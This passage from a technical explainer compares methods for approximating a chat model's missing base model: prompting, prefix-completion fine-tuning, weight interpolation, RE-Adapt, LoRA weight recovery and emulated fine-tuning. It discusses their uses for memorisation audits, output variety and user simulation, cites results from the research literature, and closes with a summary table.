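An auditor who wants to know what a chatbot's weights contain after post-training has a reason to use this method even when the base model is public. The reverted model answers that question more directly than the base model does, because it starts from the chat model's weights. If the question is only what the model stored in pretraining, a public base model is enough. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted gigabytes of training data from open models such as Pythia using existing techniques.

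The reverted Llama 2 models recited much less than their bases, so an auditor shouldn't treat a failure to recite as proof that a passage is absent from the training data, or use a reverted model to estimate how often the base model would recite.

An auditor looking for post-training data should prompt the chat model directly instead of reverting it. Barbero and colleagues extracted examples this way, and a base model trained on them recovered a meaningful part of the chat model's performance.

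### Comparing a model before and after post-training

This use needs the reverted model to match the base model on whatever the researcher is measuring. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests how well models know real-world statistics, compares five chat models with their base versions. It leaves out a sixth, Microsoft's Phi-4, because Microsoft did not release the base model. It would be tempting to fill the gap with a reverted Phi-4, but the comparison would then measure

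chat − reverted = (chat − base) + (base − reverted)

where each term is a score on the test. The first bracket is the effect of post-training. The second is the reverted model's error, which nobody can calculate without the base model. Suppose the base model would score 83 on a knowledge test, the chat model scores 80, and the reverted model scores 76 because the fine-tuning did some damage. Post-training lowered the score by 3 points, but the chat model beats the reverted model by 4, so post-training would seem to have helped.

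Comparing internal activity has the same problem. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow subject leaves a trace that researchers can detect by subtracting the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's. The trace was about as easy to detect when they subtracted the base model's activity instead, even though that difference also included all the effects of post-training. The difference between a chat model and its reverted version would also contain traces of the fine-tuning documents. These traces should be fainter for general web text than for a narrow subject, but a researcher could still mistake them for effects of post-training.

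Even when chat models are compared with their true base models, the result can depend heavily on the prompt. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and chat models on the GSM8K maths problems. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without giving worked examples, the base models did better, by as much as 32.67% for Llama 3 70B. The chat models matched or beat them only when the prompt included examples. An approximate base model would make such results very hard to interpret, so a model family with public base versions is a better choice for studying post-training in general.

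### Producing varied text

When the goal is varied text, resembling the original base model matters only insofar as it helps produce that variety. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, measured how much post-training reduces it. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions, Meta's own and three from a public recipe called Tulu. One Tulu version had only instruction tuning (SFT), one had direct preference optimisation (DPO), and one had the full recipe, including reinforcement learning.

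When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's version chose it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 more than any other number, but their choices were far closer to uniform. West and Potts found that differences in sampling randomness did not explain the gap.

The models also played rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game against a program that had access to the probability of each move. The program always countered the most likely move, so a predictable player lost. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter models.

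| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hiding game |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In the hiding game, instruction tuning alone accounts for about half of the gap between the base model and Meta's version. Reverting the model would therefore have to undo the effects of instruction tuning as well as reinforcement learning to make it as unpredictable as its base.

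In a test of creative writing, people compared four-line poems by the base model, Meta's chat version and the full Tulu version. They judged the base model's poem the most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant, and they liked it best on only one. The test was small, with four topics and five poems per model, but the results suggest that someone who wants pleasant poems is better off keeping the chat model.

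Nobody seems to have run these tests on a reverted model. The number and game tests would be easy to run on gpt-oss-20b-base because they have a known ideal answer and so don't require the original base model. A reverted model that writes varied news reports could still write uniform fiction, since *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* found that the difference between two versions of GPT-3.5 clearly depended on genre.

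### Simulating human users

Developers test chatbots by having another model play the user. They usually prompt a chat model for this, but its messages are often clearer, more complete and more cooperative than a real person's. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues instead trained two models to write the user's side of real conversations with ChatGPT. They trained the larger one, UserLM-8b, from the base version of Llama 3 8B on 343,951 conversations, each with a short description of what the user wanted.

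| Measure | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in opening messages | 74.42% | 94.55% | 94.01% |
| AI detector's average confidence that a person wrote the message | 3.31% | 80.21% | 90.15% |
| Kept to the user's role when the assistant asked for the answer | 38.85% | 93.95% | not measured |

GPT-4o, acting as the assistant, scored 74.6% on maths and programming tasks when GPT-4o also simulated the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues see the lower score as more realistic. But part of the drop may have occurred because UserLM-8b passed on less of the information needed for the task (about 76%, compared with 85% for GPT-4o) and often added demands of its own.

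A base model is a good starting point for a user simulator, but it needs further training to simulate users well. On conversations from a separate dataset, the Llama 3 8B base model without this training had a perplexity of 40.86 on the users' messages when given their aims, slightly worse than the chat version's 36.29. UserLM-8b, which was trained to simulate users, had a perplexity of 7.42. A reverted model would therefore need the same training.

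Naous and colleagues also trained simulators from chat models, and these predicted real users less well than the simulators trained from base models. The one based on the 8-billion-parameter chat model had a perplexity of 27.25, worse than the 18.45 of the one based on a 1-billion-parameter chat model. Even training every weight on a million examples did not remove the disadvantage of starting from an assistant. Prefix-completion fine-tuning typically uses far fewer examples, so it may not remove it either.

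A researcher could revert the chat version of Llama 3 8B, train it as a user simulator, and see whether its perplexity is closer to 7.42 or 27.25. Until someone tries this, a public base model from another family is the safer starting point.

### Using a released base model or a prompt

A released base model is the best choice for almost all of these uses because it needs no training and adds no error of its own. The main complication is deciding which checkpoint counts as the base, as with Trinity-Large-TrueBase.

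When there is no base model, the cheapest alternative is to prompt a chat model in a way that makes a document the likeliest next text. iter.ca's *Getting chat-tuned models to act kinda like base models* describes setting up a context in which the model has to supply the contents of a web page or file. The weights don't change, so the output follows

p_chat(document | context)

and any influence that post-training has on this probability remains. The post's author noticed such influence in Anthropic's Claude, which tended to avoid unsafe content even when it was writing a user's message. When told that the year was 2030, it wrote web pages dated 2030 but filled them with news from around the end of its training data.

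Naous and colleagues found a similar limit when they told the chat models to write short messages, reveal information gradually and make occasional typing errors. An AI detector still rated the results as almost certainly machine-written. Prompting is reasonable for generating a few documents or exploring an idea. It is less reliable than fine-tuning for a memorisation audit, because the model may make up a web page instead of reciting a real one. Prompting also didn't work for Morris on gpt-oss.

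### Mixing or adding weights

Someone who has both the base and chat weights can make models that lie between them. This is called partial adaptation:

W_λ = W_base + λ × (W_chat − W_base)

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, and λ = 1 gives the chat model. In *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried nine values of λ on 18 pairs of models. They tested the models on 21 language tasks, such as classifying text or extracting an answer from a passage, with worked examples in the prompt. The best value was below 1 for every pair, and for 17 pairs an intermediate model beat both the base and chat versions. Llama 3 8B scored 59.4 as a base model, 58.3 as a chat model and 61.9 halfway between. However, the halfway model was a worse assistant than the chat model, with a win rate 15.81 points lower on AlpacaEval.

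These gains are slightly inflated, because İrsoy and colleagues chose the best λ on the same benchmark they used to measure them. The method also can't replace a missing base model, since the formula contains W_base. It suits someone who has a base model but wants to keep some of the assistant's abilities.

A similar adjustment is possible without the base weights. If a trainer has reverted a chat model with a LoRA update BA, then

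W_μ = W_chat + μ × BA

gives a range of models from the chat model (μ = 0) to the reverted one (μ = 1). Adjusting μ would be a cheap way to look for a better match to the base model, or for a model that writes varied text but still follows simple instructions. Nobody seems to have tried this with prefix-completion fine-tuning.

RE-Adapt also uses the difference between chat and base weights, but for a different purpose. Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, wanted to teach a model new facts from plain documents without weakening the assistant. They trained an update Ψ on the base model, using the documents, and then added the post-training difference back:

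W_new = W_base + α × Ψ + β × (W_chat − W_base)

Setting both α and β to 0.5 worked well. They trained Llama 3 8B on news articles from 2020 and measured how much of the correct answer appeared in its replies:

| Model | Questions about the news articles | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 33 | 46 |
| Chat model trained directly on the articles | 38 | 39 |
| RE-Adapt | 46 | 52 |

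The middle row shows a chat model trained on plain documents, which is also how raw-text reversion works. The model learned something from the articles but became worse at answering other questions. Part of that loss is intended in reversion, because the model is supposed to stop answering by default. RE-Adapt is clearly better for someone who wants an assistant that knows the new documents.

Fleshman and Van Durme's analysis of the weight difference also shows why a small LoRA update can't restore the original weights. In the Llama 3 layers they plotted, a rank-128 approximation captured more than half of the variance in the post-training change but missed a substantial part. Morris listed a rank of 16, and even the best update of that rank would miss more.

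### Recovering the original weights from several LoRA versions

Under special conditions, it is possible to recover the original weights almost exactly. Suppose a developer makes several versions of one model with LoRA and publishes only the merged weights. For each matrix, version i has the weights W′_i = W + M_i, where W is the same in every version and M_i has low rank. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, find W by minimising

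Σ ‖ W′_i − (W + M_i) ‖², with the rank of each M_i at most r

Their method first estimates W as the average of the published matrices. It subtracts this guess from each published matrix and keeps only the r largest components of the difference as the estimate of M_i. It then subtracts those estimates from the published matrices and averages the results to get a better guess, repeating these steps until the guess stops changing. The method needs no training text and never runs the language model.

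Horwitz and colleagues tested weight recovery on versions of Mistral 7B that they had fine-tuned themselves. With 12 instruction-tuned versions, the typical squared error in a weight was about 10^−16.5, compared with 10^−8.7 for a single fine-tuned version. With 8 versions trained by direct preference optimisation, it was about 10^−22. Recovery took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

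Recovering the weights that several LoRA versions of a model share meets the strictest definition of removing the assistant, but only if those shared weights are the base weights. Many people have published LoRA versions of popular chat models, but these start from the chat model. Applying the method to versions of gpt-oss-20b would therefore return gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI has already published. To recover the base model, one would need several versions that OpenAI had made from it separately using LoRA. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no major model released in this way, and their method doesn't cover post-training that changes all the weights freely.

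### Combining the predictions of several models

Emulated fine-tuning works with probabilities instead of weights. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, use it to make a large base model behave like an assistant:

log p(token) = log p_large base + (log p_small chat − log p_small base) + constant

The bracket shows how post-training changed the small model's prediction, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. On a set of programming problems, Llama 2 7B Chat solved 12.8% and the 70-billion-parameter chat version solved 28.0%. The large base model alone solved 20.7%. Adding the small pair raised this modestly to 22.0%, or to 25.6% when the researchers amplified the difference between the large and small base models.

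To approximate a missing base model, the formula has to run in the other direction:

log p_large base ≈ log p_large chat − (log p_small chat − log p_small base) + constant

The approximation relies on post-training having changed both model sizes in the same way. Suppose that after a prefix, the large chat model gives a 90% probability to starting a reply and 10% to continuing the text. If the small chat model gives a reply 95% and its base model gives it 2%, the formula reduces the large model's probability of replying to about 1%. But if post-training affected the small model less, and its chat version gives a reply only 50%, the result is about 16%. Mitchell and colleagues tested adding the difference, but nobody seems to have measured how well subtracting it recovers a base model.

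This approach could suit a family such as Qwen3.5, where Alibaba released base models in only some sizes. It runs three models for every token, needs access to their probabilities, and requires them to share a vocabulary. The two small models add little computation if the chat model is much larger. The approach won't work for gpt-oss, because OpenAI didn't release a base version of either size.

### Choosing a method

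If the base model is missing but a smaller base and assistant pair from the same family is public, subtraction and prefix-completion fine-tuning are worth comparing on a size whose true base is available. Without such a pair, fine-tuning is usually the best remaining option for anyone who needs more than a few prompted documents. It is cheap and can work even through a company's fine-tuning service. Its errors matter little for showing that a model has memorised a passage, and a writer can judge the variety of its output directly. But the fine-tuned model cannot stand in for the base model when measuring the effects of post-training, because nobody can tell how much of a difference the fine-tuning caused.

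| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it recovers | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released base model | Base weights | Running the model | The base model itself | May have trained on instruction data |
| Prompting for documents | Ability to prompt the chat model | No training | Some document-like text | Post-training still affects the content; some models resist |
| Prefix-completion fine-tuning | Chat weights or a fine-tuning service | From a few dollars to several days on a GPU server | Text continuation by default, and some memorised text | Unknown distance from the base model; traces of both post-training and the new documents |
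| Partial adaptation | Base and chat weights | Simple arithmetic, plus testing values of λ | A mixture of base and chat model | Can't replace a missing base; weaker instruction following |
| RE-Adapt | Base and chat weights | Training on the new documents | An assistant with new knowledge | Keeps the assistant by design |
| Recovery from LoRA versions | Several LoRA versions made from the same base | Minutes on desktop graphics cards | Nearly exact original weights | Returns whatever model the versions share; suitable releases are rare |
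| Subtracting a small model's post-training | Probabilities from the large chat model and a smaller base and chat pair | Three models run for every token | An estimate of the base model's predictions | Assumes post-training affected both sizes equally; untested for this purpose |
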